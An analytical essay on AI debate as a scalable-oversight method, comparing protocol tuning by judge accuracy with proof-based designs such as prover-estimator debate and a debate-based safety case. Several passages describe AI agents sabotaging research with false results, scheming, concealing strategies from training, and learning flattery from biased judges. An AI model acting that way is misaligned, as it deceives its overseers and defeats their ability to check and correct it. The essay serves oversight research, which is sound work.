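# Hill-climbing on judge accuracy as a research strategy for AI debate

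## Debate, its judges and the practice of hill-climbing

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Two models argue about a question or a piece of work, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them has won. Developers can use the verdict to accept or reject an answer, or as a reward for training the models. The rules of a debate, called its protocol, set who speaks when, what each party sees, how the judge decides and what reward the winner gets. Many researchers look for good protocols by hill-climbing on judge accuracy, which means they run debates on questions whose answers they already know, count how often the judge is right, and keep the changes that raise the count.

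Developers need something like debate because of how they train models now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good work from bad. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists tasks where they struggle: confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, evaluating a literature review takes a lot of time, and finding a race condition in code (a bug that depends on the order in which parts of a program run) takes careful reasoning. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out an entire quantitative social science project. Such an agent could compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and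 build its paper around the most surprising one, and a reader might never know.

The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable supervision that stays effective after they reach broadly human-level performance.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrived at debate by asking what a person can do when a task gets harder. On easy tasks, the person can show the machine what to do. On harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognize success. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second machine could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of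 that criticism. In debate, the criticism continues until it reaches something the person can judge.

In the basic game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making a limited number of short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of one model, which trains by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go.

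Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have raised the passport problem unaided, but only has to follow this one line of argument, which the opponents chose because each thought it the other's weakest point. The judge does not have to survey all the considerations for and against each place.

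The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, so training it to win also trains it to be honest. They did not claim to have shown this for human judges, and they wrote that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

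They did have a mathematical reason for hope. Replace the human with a fast algorithm *H*, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. With a single agent, who presents an answer and its evidence for direct judging, *H* can settle the problems in the class NP, meaning those whose solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them. With an opponent, Alice wins if she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y* from Bob:

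∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

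Counting primes shows how such a limited judge can decide such hard problems. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among all numbers of up to *n* bits. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> such numbers, too many for the judge to test, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about *n* rounds only a single number is in dispute. The judge has to do only some addition and subtraction and one primality check. Bob, however, must know at each step which half-count is wrong, and the theorem assumes he can. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

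"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time and was not changed afterwards. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to claim the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not falsify. After six pixels, the judge chose between the two claimed digits, and it picked the true one for 88.9% of images. With four pixels instead of six, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

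These first accuracy figures for debate slightly overstate its benefit, because the judge alone chose among ten digits, while the judge of a debate chose between two. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. In that fairer comparison, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. The debaters were also strong. They searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, using the judge itself in the search, instead of learning from examples. In the main version, the liar got credit if any one of the nine possible lies succeeded. Making the liar commit in advance was a change of protocol, and comparing the judge's accuracy with and without it measured its effect, which is a small example of the method this report examines.

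### Verdicts, training and the choice of sides

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Debate supplies the reward while the model learns, and they note that the trained model can then answer directly, without a debate. Most experiments since then have used a cheaper method, instructing finished models to debate and testing whether the judge reaches better verdicts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that they were measuring judge accuracy without any training, as a proxy for how useful the protocol would be as a training signal. They thought it sensible to check this before paying for training runs.

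The two uses call for different measures. For a verdict, what matters is whether the judge is right. For training, what matters is whether the model's own answers improve, and the natural measure is proposal accuracy, the share of its solutions that are correct whatever the judge says. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, names this as the metric it finally cares about. (A third use of the word has little to do with either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sets judge-mediated debate apart from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote.)

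Protocols also differ in whether the debaters choose what to defend. In the original game they do, and both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues counted this as a safety feature, since no debater is rewarded for arguing a case it knows to be false. Yet they assigned the sides in their experiment, and most later experimenters have done the same. One reason is that honesty is the winning strategy if an honest debater beats every liar, and experimenters can test this only in debates that include a liar. Bowman (2023) gave another reason in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. When a person volunteers to defend a claim, others can usually assume that the person believes it, but Bowman did not want to assume that a language model would choose the side its evidence best supports. Bowman compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat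 suspect.

Assigning sides works well for questions with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. It works badly for open-ended tasks, because there may be no ready-made wrong answer for the second debater to defend, and two capable models choosing their own answers will often produce the same solution and have nothing to argue about. Proposer-critic protocols avoid this problem by using a single solution, which the proposer offers, the critic argues against, and the judge accepts or rejects. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in both roles on mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer, Alice, was rewarded with the share of votes in her favour, and the critic, Bob, with the rest, before any penalties for length or format. Alice could choose which answer to defend, but Bob's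 reward always depended on the solution being rejected, even when it was correct, so this design frees only Alice from having to lie.

### Baselines and stand-ins

A judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate may have been just as accurate before it, so experimenters compare debate with the judge answering alone, and usually also with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced the consultancy baseline in a study with people in every role. The judge could question the consultant, an expert assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant had twice a debater's word limit, so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

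Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a person also faces one expert of unknown reliability. But it is harsh to assume that the expert must argue for the wrong answer half of the time, and a protocol can beat consultancy without being very good. Kenton and colleagues made this point about their own results in 2024, and regarded beating a judge working alone as much stronger evidence.

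The other difficulty is finding a judge who is sufficiently less capable than the model. The experimenter must know the right answers to score the judge's verdicts, so the questions cannot lie beyond human knowledge. Bowman and colleagues adopted a solution called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenter chooses a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than some expert. The supervisor works without the expert's help, and the expert marks the result at the end. In practice, an answer key usually takes the expert's place.

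The most common way to give debaters an advantage over the judge has been to withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues drew their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Their debaters could read the full science fiction story, while the judge saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had verified. Before the debate, the judges could do little better than guess, and in 91% of cases they put the chance of either answer between 45% and 55%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports similar tests, in which the expert debaters have the text and the judges do not. Researchers call this information asymmetry. It dates back to the 2018 experiment with hidden digits, in which Irving and colleagues replaced a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more".

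The drawback of this replacement is that quotations can supply missing information, and in a long enough debate will cover the whole story, as Bowman remarked, but they can't make a judge better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gap between people and superhuman systems will extend to reasoning and knowledge of many kinds, so they used weaker language models as judges and, on most of their tasks, showed them everything the debaters saw. Model judges are also cheap and quick, which helps when running the same test many times. In the 2026 training study, the weaker judge represented a previous-generation model overseeing its successor. Carro, Mester and colleagues used both kinds of stand-in in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), collecting 507 judgments from non-experts and many thousands from language models on the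 same scientific topics. As the title suggests, results can differ depending on which stand-in is used.

### The loop

In hill-climbing, a team first fixes the judge, the debaters and a set of tasks with known answers, the ground truth, which the judge does not see. It runs debates under its current protocol and measures judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. Then it changes a rule and runs the debates again. If accuracy rises, the team keeps the new rule and makes the next change from there.

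Suppose a team has 500 hard physics questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two copies of a strong model each defend an assigned answer with one statement and one rebuttal, and a small model judges. The judge is correct on 340 questions, or 68%. The team reads the transcripts of the other 160 and notices that the judge often sides with a debater who calls the opponent's derivation "riddled with errors" without naming one. It adds a rule that a rebuttal must quote the exact line it disputes. On the second run, 51 verdicts change from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong, which raises accuracy to 72.4%. Chance alone would seldom produce such an uneven split. The team keeps the rule, and next week it may try a third round, a word limit or a different instruction to the judge.

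Real projects follow the method less neatly. Bowman and colleagues come closest to describing it in print. They separate an inner loop, where non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model, from an outer loop, where researchers revise the oversight technique and try again. They want a technique that works on the first attempt, with no answer key to correct it. In its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Anthropic set out a similar roadmap: pick a task, look at earlier attempts and decide what to do differently, and get debate to work with untrained debaters before training them. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so the team dropped rebuttals and had each debater write a single opening case. It then trained debaters and judge together, and judge accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. In his talk, Bowman said of this work and the human debates that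 the protocol basically seemed to work and that there was "a lot more turning the crank" to do.

Researchers have usually hill-climbed on judge accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five earlier debate papers that evaluate protocols by it, and proposes a different test. Arcadia Alignment runs a similar loop on proposal accuracy, replacing training with best-of-N (sampling many outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest), which takes less compute. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers on the human debates described the gap between the two measures, saying that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal was to train robustly truthful models.

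Other researchers design protocols from proofs. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's case depends too delicately on its supporting claims. They prove that, for problems of a certain kind, this rule makes honest play the best strategy for both sides. Unlike a measured score, which applies only to the debaters, judge and questions that produced it, a proof covers every strategy that its assumptions allow, including those nobody has thought of.

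Researchers who hill-climb on judge accuracy use questions whose answers they can check, mostly with debaters that play their assigned roles as instructed. Developers want debate to work on questions whose answers nobody can check, and with debaters that have trained hard to win or that pursue unintended aims. If a protocol has been tuned to high judge accuracy in the first setting, how much reason is there to expect true verdicts and honest models in the second?

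## The argument for improving protocols by measurement, premise by premise

No single text makes the whole case for hill-climbing. Its supporters defend parts of it in papers, talks and comment threads, and some of the best support comes from theorists who would rather begin with a proof. Assembled, the argument has five premises:

1. Whether debate works depends on facts about judges and models that proofs leave open.
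2. Researchers can measure those facts on questions whose answers they know.
3. Gains on such questions carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.
4. Fast feedback finds and repairs faults that nobody predicted.
5. A better score reflects better oversight.

If all the premises hold, developers should keep running the loop, and a protocol that has improved judge accuracy enough deserves some trust on real work. The premise about finding faults mostly explains why the loop is worth the effort, so the argument could hold without it. The argument would fail if the gains didn't carry over to questions without an answer key, or if judge accuracy rose without oversight improving.

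### What the premises need

Theorists accept that their proofs leave empirical questions open. The theorems treat the human judge as an oracle that correctly answers any simple enough question, but real judges are biased and inconsistent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their argument to secure. The proofs also assume that true claims have arguments with a certain structure, and Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, wrote that their work does not resolve whether most questions have such arguments in practice. But experimenters may be measuring the wrong facts. The relevant behavior for training is that of debaters who have learned to play about as well as they can, and prompted models may fall far short of that, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged of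 their own untrained debaters.

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains why testing on questions with known answers is supposed to help. If a protocol lifts non-experts to expert performance, that is evidence that experts using the same protocol would produce reliable superhuman work. This inference holds only if the test can detect the failures that matter, and a test of a few hundred debates is not very sensitive. A team that saw no wrong verdicts in 500 debates could rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 0.6%. In practice judges make many errors, and a failure confined to one rare kind of argument would hardly change their average accuracy. Irving has complained that most debate experiments since 2020 lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate efficiently.

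Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, is fairly confident that models will generalise well enough to be useful from fields where answers can be checked to less clear-cut questions. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau wrote that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect this. On this view, the open question is how much it takes to make that generalisation more reliable by training with debate.

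However, questions with answer keys are an unusual sample, because they tend to be questions that somebody could settle, often by a short argument. Buhl and colleagues warn that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. They expect this to matter in AI research, where a good researcher's taste can be hard to defend step by step. An experienced scientist may correctly sense that an experiment will fail and still lose a debate about it. Tuning a protocol on physics problems would never reveal that weakness. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends two checks before using debate to label rewards on a new kind of task. The first is whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the second is whether the judge verifies the critique or just trusts it. This is sensible advice, but the first check also requires some known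 answers.

Pfau suggested narrowing the gap by showing the debaters a textbook proof, hiding it from the judge, and having them debate whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The question has a definite answer, but the debaters have to argue about what would make a proof natural or clear, and that kind of argument is much closer to research advice than to arithmetic.

The history of debate gives some support to the premise about unpredicted faults. Beth Barnes ran into obfuscated arguments while running debates between people, and theorists have been working on the problem ever since. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a smaller case, in which an AI judge agreed with a lone consultant about 90% of the time. This made consultancy look worse than it needed to, so the next team trained a better calibrated judge and repeated the comparison. Both faults showed up when people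 ran the protocols. Repeated testing and repair helps much less with faults that the tests can't detect, and the finished protocol may still contain them. Some faults may appear only in more capable models, and a model may have an incentive to conceal others, for instance by avoiding certain strategies so that training does not reinforce them.

The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, and takes this as a sign that further optimisation will be safe. But an accuracy score counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm in training than others. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over many debates, and worry only about systematic ones. Suppose one judge errs at random in 20% of debates. It still rewards right answers far more often than wrong ones, so training pushes the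 model in the right direction. Another judge errs in only 5% of debates, but always in favour of answers that flatter the reader. Training with the second judge would teach the model to flatter, even though that judge is more accurate.

### A guarantee at equilibrium

Theorists instead look for rules under which honesty is the best strategy for debaters who play as well as they can, and then ask whether training will produce such debaters. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on this approach, setting out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

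The setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and fears sabotage, such as false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They have trained the agent by debate and need to defend four claims about it.

The first premise is that the agent has become good at the debate game, meaning that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. The second is that in every such equilibrium the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that this fraction stays small during deployment, and for this the sketch relies on continuing to debate the agent's actions and retrain it while it works. The fourth is that the setting can tolerate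 that many errors. Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as if a hostile system had chosen them, and argue that an agent with no outside connection and regular resets could still do only limited damage.

The argument relies on an equilibrium because developers cannot establish an agent's honesty by sampling answers that nobody can check. If a proof shows that every good equilibrium of the game is honest, developers only have to show that training has reached a good equilibrium, and they can investigate that without knowing any right answers. They also only have to show that the debaters are not passing up reward they could have had, without defining or detecting scheming.

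The claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct rests on an imaginary computation that Buhl and colleagues call *M*. It would produce every possible argument and counterargument and put every branch to a human judge, or to a simulation of one, which is far too much work to do in practice. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same results as *M* with a fraction of the work, and also argue that *M* gives true answers, which depends partly on the judges. Trial debates could test the judges by comparing their judgments with the ground truth in fields like mathematics, and by looking for known biases elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues note that the results might not generalise to fields without answers, and that nobody knows how low the systematic error would have to be. Judge accuracy, which hill-climbing tries to raise, therefore supports one part of one of the four claims in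 the theorists' argument.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the sketch. They do not know how to show that debaters have explored all the well-rewarded strategies. Their evidence that ordinary training could find the equilibrium in reasonable time comes from a result about games small enough to write out as a table, and debate between language models is too large for that. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Critics of hill-climbing say that its experiments describe debaters who are nowhere near equilibrium, but the safety case is open to a related objection, because actual debaters may never reach the equilibrium it describes.

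### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

The safety case needs a protocol with a provably honest equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of the one Buhl and colleagues had in mind. In older recursive protocols, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob has to pick out a false one. If the argument is obfuscated, he can't, and he usually loses even when both debaters know that something in it is wrong. Bob's job is easier in the new protocol because he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

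1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small opening reward if a random draw from that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the current claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
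4. The protocol draws truth values from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. This checks his new numbers against his old one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When the claim is simple enough, the human judge decides it directly, and this decision replaces the random draw.

In each round, Alice's reward is

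ρ<sup>−*k*</sup> × *s* × (*v* − *p*)

and Bob's is the negative of that. Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The value *v* is 1 if the draw (or the judge) makes the claim true and 0 if not, and *s* is −1, 0 or 1 according to whether Alice called *p* too high, about right or too low. The number of rounds still to come is *k*, and ρ is a constant greater than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate approaches the judge. Suppose Bob put a claim at 70% and Alice called that too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 40%, she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the weight for that round.

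An honest Alice can win because Bob cannot keep his lies consistent to the end. If his first probability is badly wrong, he either keeps lying until the judge contradicts him or starts telling the truth at some point and contradicts his own earlier number. Alice knows the right answers, so she predicts the direction correctly, and because the stakes are higher in that round, she gains more than she lost before.

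Now suppose that Alice is lying, and has split her claim into ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, though neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, nine times out of ten it is true and Bob's number was 0.1 too low, and one time in ten it is false and his number was 0.9 too high. These errors cancel on average, so Alice gains nothing by saying that he is too low or too high, even though Bob hasn't found the false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot usefully distinguish from the truth, and whose computing needs are not too much greater than hers. How much greater depends on the number of subclaims, *q*, because the bound contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob by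 a procedure that no one could run, because it consults the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but leaves training to find him.

The protocol requires Alice's honest arguments to be stable. A way of breaking up a claim is ρ-stable if the main answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In a small version of an example in the paper, nine studies have tested a drug, six of them found that it works, and the claim is that most of the nine did. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 3. A chain of nine steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 9. If each study or step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong at most 15% of the time and the chain at most 45%.

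If Alice knows only a delicate argument for a true claim, she will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because Bob can still beat false claims. They suggest sending mathematical proofs, which are clearly affected, to a program that checks proofs. The effect on everyday questions is less clear. Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but a judge would need some way of knowing that the evidence is independent.

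The main result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. In any close approximation to one, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that on nearly all questions she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. "Nearly all" is a demanding requirement, since with a ρ of 3 and three levels of subclaims, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires each condition to hold on all but about one question in 8,100. In a comment on the 2025 post, Irving added the condition that Bob must in effect know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

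Proofs need debugging as well. An earlier preprint of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors.

### A guarantee for every question

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, also published a simpler protocol in 2026 (Li and colleagues) that does away with Bob's probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors among them. This measure is called fractional block sensitivity and is the same as ρ. If it exceeds a preset limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds set by the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim. The human judge decides the final subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge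 agrees with her.

Alice says that six of the nine studies support the drug. If most of the nine do not, at least two of her six statements are false, so Bob has at least a one in three chance of finding a false one by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about medicine. If she had claimed only five, a single false statement could overturn the result, and his minimum chance would drop to one in five. With the limit set at 3, the rules would not allow the five-study argument.

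After *d* levels, a lying Alice loses with a probability of at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. For a limit of 3 and three levels, that is one chance in 27. The debaters can play repeatedly to improve the odds of catching a lie, because an honest Alice with suitable arguments never loses and so a single loss exposes a lie. Eighty runs would catch a lie with 95% probability and require 80 small human judgments, while checking the whole tree of subclaims would require 729.

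Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately, which makes it stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning that it is best for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable without that dependence.

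They also prove that a protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, and can only ask it questions, needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions for problems of this kind. Hill-climbing on the rules cannot reduce that number unless the new rules exploit something about how people judge.

The theorem also assumes that judges answer the final subclaims correctly. If they instead erred at random on 5% of them, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 80 runs about 98% of the time, so a single loss would not prove that she was dishonest. Developers might fix this by asking several judges about each subclaim, but only if the judges do not all make the same mistake, which someone would have to measure.

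### Training small models to play

The theorems describe what good players would do, and Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such players in *When Debate Fails*. They ran prover-estimator debates on the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions, with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

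Training lasted up to 100 iterations. In each, the models held three debates per claim, and the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's labels. Guan and Hou updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for making arguments that led to correct answers.

The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities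 near 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and they deny that scale explains the failure. Their evidence does not seem strong enough to support this. They describe agents settling into degenerate strategies, but a flat KL divergence means that the prover's strategy barely changed, and their schedule gave it only about 20 updates. The theorem assumes a prover that knows the answer to each subclaim and can construct a stable argument. These models could not reliably write a relevant subclaim, so the theorem does not apply to them. The reward also departed from the original game, in which Bob earns whatever Alice loses, because this estimator learned directly from the judge's labels. Guan and Hou themselves list model size, shallow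 debates and the lack of any test for obfuscation among their limitations.

Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model can still show that an honest equilibrium in theory does not make learning easy. They can also identify what has to work first, which is coherent subclaims, a usable estimator and a judge whose labels are not too noisy. They can't show whether, once those are in place, a model would learn to be honest or find a way to cheat. The paper also gives a small reason for caution about scores. In a comparison run without any training, the estimator sometimes achieved a perfect calibration score, but Guan and Hou found that in those cases it had failed to give a valid probability, so there was nothing to mark wrong.

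### Does measured progress breed false confidence?

The objections so far are about whether the score measures what it seems to measure. Another objection is that even real improvement could do harm. In the online discussion of the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, Joe Collman asked for the argument that this kind of research makes anyone safer (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). Collman expected that, before the research led to an approach that works, it would lead to one that appears to work and then fails catastrophically.

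The mechanism is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels safer. If debate research removes the failures that researchers understand and leaves the ones they don't, perceived danger falls more than actual danger. Developers might then trust systems in unfamiliar situations, or governments might stop pressing for international coordination, because the problem seems to be under control.

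Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that this argument proves too much, because engineers in other fields mostly ignored risk compensation and safety measures such as seat belts still reduced total risk. Shah treated the loss of stronger measures as a separate worry about opportunity cost, and gave it little weight because those measures were unlikely to happen anyway. Shah put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, and did not think that stopping all work on building safe AI would slow the growth of capabilities much.

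Collman accepted the record of other fields but thought AI was different because people can build AI systems without understanding them and may not be able to recover from a single failure. They might therefore never be able to correct an overconfident estimate through experience. Collman and Shah did not reach agreement. Shah thought they really disagreed about whether technical work could do much to prevent a catastrophe without enormous international coordination, and that further argument would not settle this.

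Collman said that researchers who keep adjusting a method until it passes their tests are doing by hand roughly what gradient descent does when it trains a model to pass tests. Doing this by hand is less bad, Collman said, but the tests are no longer an independent check on a method that people had other reasons to trust. Collman thought it would be valuable to learn how and when debate fails catastrophically, but doubted the value of showing that some version of it scores higher on a benchmark.

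Fabien Roger, also in the discussion, was more hopeful about finding out. Roger argued that as long as training explores the available strategies, even a scheming model has to be as convincing as it can on most inputs, because training would remove any other behaviour. Debate would then probably be adequate for models slightly smarter than people, in settings where rare failures are tolerable. Researchers could test this by training AI systems to sabotage research projects despite the safeguards and seeing whether they succeed.

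Shah is right that an argument against nearly all safety work should arouse suspicion. But the seat-belt comparison supports hill-climbing less than it might seem to, because people know that seat belts work from counts of deaths in real crashes, and there is no such count for debates on questions that nobody can check. The objection seems to be a better reason to run tests like Roger's, and to be cautious about what we conclude from a high score, than to give up on measurement.

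### Proofs that propose, experiments that select

Few people in this field want only proofs or only experiments. Barnes is more excited about work that combines the two than about pure theory, and Buhl and colleagues would add evidence from experiments and from models' internals to their own argument. One natural way to divide the work is to use theory to propose a family of protocols and experiments to choose among them.

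Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that experiments may need some flexibility for training to succeed, and they list the features worth keeping. Alice should both break up the problem and choose which subclaim to debate next, while Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty. Alice should earn a reward in each round for predicting the direction of Bob's inconsistency. The judge should decide only the last claim, and Bob should train against a given Alice, as the equilibrium requires. Everything else is open to hill-climbing, including the number of subclaims, how Bob reports his probabilities and the judge's instructions.

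Their theorem also suggests tracking a different number, Alice's average reward. An Alice who knows the answers and has stable arguments can secure at least a certain reward, and a good enough Bob can keep an Alice who is often wrong below that level. So her reward indicates whether training has worked, and a team can measure it without an answer key. But a weak Bob also raises Alice's reward, so a team that hill-climbed on it would have to keep checking it, perhaps by freezing Alice, training Bob for longer and seeing whether her reward falls.

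Guan and Hou end with a plan that fits this approach. They would first make sure that the judge's labels are reliable, using claims that a program can check. Then they would measure how well the prover breaks up claims before any training, and train the estimator by itself until its probabilities are good. They would train the two models together only after that, and finish with tests that use deliberately hidden flaws. Each stage checks an assumption of the proof, so if a stage fails, the researchers would at least know which assumption to work on.

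Experimenters can measure other assumptions without training anything. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Experimenters could also collect the arguments that honest debaters give and calculate how sensitive they are, or count how often judges get the short claims at the bottom of a debate wrong and check whether different judges get the same ones wrong. These studies still need known answers, and their results have to carry over to other fields. But a designer who finds that judges share a particular blind spot knows which claims to keep away from judges, which the designer couldn't learn from an overall accuracy of 72%.

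## What judge accuracy counts and what it leaves out

An overall accuracy of 72% can hide very different patterns of verdicts. When a proposer offers one solution and a judge accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes, which statisticians set out in a confusion table:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | true positive (*TP*) | false negative (*FN*) |
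| Solution is wrong | false positive (*FP*) | true negative (*TN*) |

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are true positives or true negatives:

accuracy = (*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

To score well, a judge has to accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. How much each ability adds to the score depends on what fraction of the solutions are correct.

Suppose judge P accepts 98% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, while judge Q, who is stricter, accepts 80% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones. Each judge receives 1,000 solutions, half of them correct. P rightly accepts 490 and rightly rejects 350. Q rightly accepts 400 and rightly rejects 440. Both are right 840 times, or 84%, but the tie breaks when the mix of solutions changes:

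| Share of solutions that are correct | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 87.2% |

The judges behave the same way in every row. Let *s* be the share of correct solutions, *a* the rate at which a judge accepts correct solutions, and *b* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Accuracy is then *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*), so a change in *s* alone can change it.

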